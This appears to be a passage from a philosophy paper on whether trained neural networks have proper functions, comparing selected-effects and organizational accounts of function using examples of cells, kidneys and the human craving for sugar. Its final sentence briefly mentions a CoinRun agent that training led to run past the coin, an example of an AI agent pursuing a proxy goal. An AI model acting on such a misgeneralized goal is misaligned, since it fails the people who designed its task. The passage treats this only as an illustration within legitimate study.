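None of these animals is a counterexample to the claim that only things that could malfunction have proper functions. Toads and hens can go wrong without malfunctioning, but their eyes and brains can also malfunction. A counterexample would have a function but be unable to malfunction. Floridi and colleagues think software is like this, but a trained network can be damaged, so it is not an obvious example.

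Instead, the animal examples weaken the reason for believing the premise. A function has to be something an item could fail to fulfil, or it would only describe what the item does. Barandiaran treats this as a point about malfunction, writing that there is no function without "room for failure or possibility of malfunctioning". But the hen can fail even when it is perfectly healthy. The comparison with planets supports only a weaker premise, that a thing has a proper function only if it could fail to perform it.

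With the weaker premise, the sceptic's argument no longer works. Even if no network could malfunction, a sound one could still fail to perform its function when a Normal condition was missing. This does not prove that networks have functions, because the beach error is a failure to perform a function only if training gave the network one. Checking whether failure is possible can rule out a proposed function that nothing could fail to perform, such as giving whatever label the weights give. Showing that a network has a function requires an account of where functions come from.

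### Norms that come from self-maintenance

The sceptic can abandon the original argument and adopt the organizational account, which says that a system has norms of its own only if it has to keep itself in existence. This is a stronger position for the sceptic because a file of frozen weights clearly does not do this.

Barandiaran contrasts things that last by default, such as tables and rocks, with things that last only while energy and matter flow through them. Living things belong to the second group, and they also make their own parts. Each part relies on the others to work in a certain way, and its function is to work in the way that they rely on. Barandiaran's simplest example is a cell with three substances, A, B and C, that produce one another:

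A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

Here F is food, W is waste and M is the material of the membrane. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane breaks down and the cell falls apart. The standard for B comes from what the rest of the cell needs, not from B's ancestors or from anyone watching.

Simple versions of the account make malfunction impossible because they count parts as functioning whenever the system is alive. Saborido, Moreno and Mossio therefore add a second level of norms, on which a part malfunctions if it does not respond when a regulator acts to change how the body is working. For example, a coronary artery malfunctions if it does not widen enough when someone runs from danger. Barandiaran objects that this definition is too narrow, because it excludes an artery that restricts blood flow while a person is resting and a regulator that fails to signal danger.

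Barandiaran's own proposal compares what a part does with the smallest sustained change that would keep the system from dying. A cell running out of food needs to take in more, and its intake has to rise faster the closer it is to starving. A part that helps, but too slowly, is *subfunctional*. One that acts in the wrong direction or at random is *malfunctional*, and one that does nothing when it is needed is *nonfunctional*. This is a clear improvement because it allows a living body to have parts that work badly.

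Garson objects that organizational theories are too liberal, because many things help to keep themselves going without having a function. An itchy rash, for instance, makes a child scratch, which keeps the rash going. Barandiaran could answer that the child's organs do not rely on the rash. Garson's other argument, that supposedly ahistorical theories depend on history, is harder to answer. Suppose one kidney fails and the other does the work of both. Barandiaran still calls the first kidney dysfunctional, because the body's organization presupposes two, and the second will eventually suffer from overwork. But a critic can ask what reason there is, other than that earlier bodies worked with two kidneys, to say that this body presupposes two and not that it is badly organized for one.

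On the organizational account, a network has no norms of its own because it does not maintain itself. A stored file of weights, like a table, lasts whether or not it does its job, and during training a separate program adjusts the weights. Barandiaran holds that artefacts have functions only through the people who design, use and repair them, much as a planet's orbit can serve the European Space Agency by directing a spacecraft towards a comet. Barandiaran leaves open whether artefacts might have functions of their own as parts of a wider way of life. The sceptic can therefore accept that a network has functions in deployment and still deny that training alone makes it supposed to do anything.

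That conclusion depends on the claim that norms require self-maintenance, which has trouble explaining reproductive functions. A man's body does not need sperm to stay alive, yet the function of sperm is surely to fertilize eggs. Some defenders of the account reply that parents and offspring form one continuing organization. But this makes a part's function depend on how earlier members of a line gave rise to later ones, which brings the account closer to the selected-effects theory.

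Barandiaran reports a criticism of the selected-effects theory: evolutionary history has no causal power in the present. The criticism also applies to networks. A trained network and one whose random weights happened to match it exactly would give the same labels, so the training history seems to make no difference. But a function can be useful in an explanation without being a cause. Mendelovici and Bourget report Neander's argument that functions help physiologists to describe how a species is designed, leaving disease aside, and to tell normal from abnormal working. An engineer who uses the trained original to decide what is wrong with a corrupted copy relies on history in a similar way.

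### People in a new environment

People also live in conditions unlike those that shaped them, so the sceptical argument should apply to them too. Cosmides and Tooby described one example, the craving for sugar. Selection favoured this craving because it led people to eat energy-rich food, and an illness that destroyed someone's appetite for sweet things could make it malfunction. The sceptic's reasoning leads to the implausible conclusion that the craving has no function, because it only ever does what its history fixed and so cannot malfunction.

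By the historical standard, neither the craving nor the cow-and-camel network is malfunctioning, because each works as it did in the conditions that shaped it. The function of each is also open to the same dispute. If the craving's function is to make people eat sweet things, it succeeds in a sweet shop, but if its function is to keep them well nourished, it often fails there. The main difference is that the selected-effects theory clearly gives functions to products of natural selection, while philosophers still disagree about whether it gives them to products of training.

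The organizational account treats the two cases differently. In one version of Barandiaran's example, a cell can die from too much food as well as too little. A person whose weight has become dangerous is like a cell near the upper limit, and a craving that makes him eat more adds to the danger. By Barandiaran's definition, the craving then seems to be malfunctional, even if its mechanism is the same as in his healthy ancestors. The network is not malfunctional, because it has no norms of its own. A sceptic who adopts this account must give up the idea that people and networks go wrong in the same way when their surroundings change.

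Oderberg and colleagues reverse the comparison by imagining modern people back on the savanna. Many could not run far barefoot on rough ground or cope with the microbes and the food. If malfunction is the inability to do what selection favoured in the ancestral environment, then modern feet seem to malfunction. Oderberg and colleagues deny that they malfunction in any sense that concerns welfare. A selected-effects theorist can deny it too, by pointing out that ancestral feet hardened through years of use. The Normal conditions for running barefoot therefore include a barefoot childhood as well as rough ground.

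Someone who eats another bag of sweets, knowing that sugar is bad for his teeth, may be open to criticism, as Toribio's logician is, but his taste for sugar is not. He also hasn't necessarily failed at anything he was trying to do. Soares made a similar point about people who use condoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of function-based theories of content generally agree that a statement about a thing's function does not by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything. If selection favoured a taste for sugar, that doesn't mean people should eat more of it. Likewise, if training favoured going right, that doesn't mean anyone should want the CoinRun agent to run past the coin.
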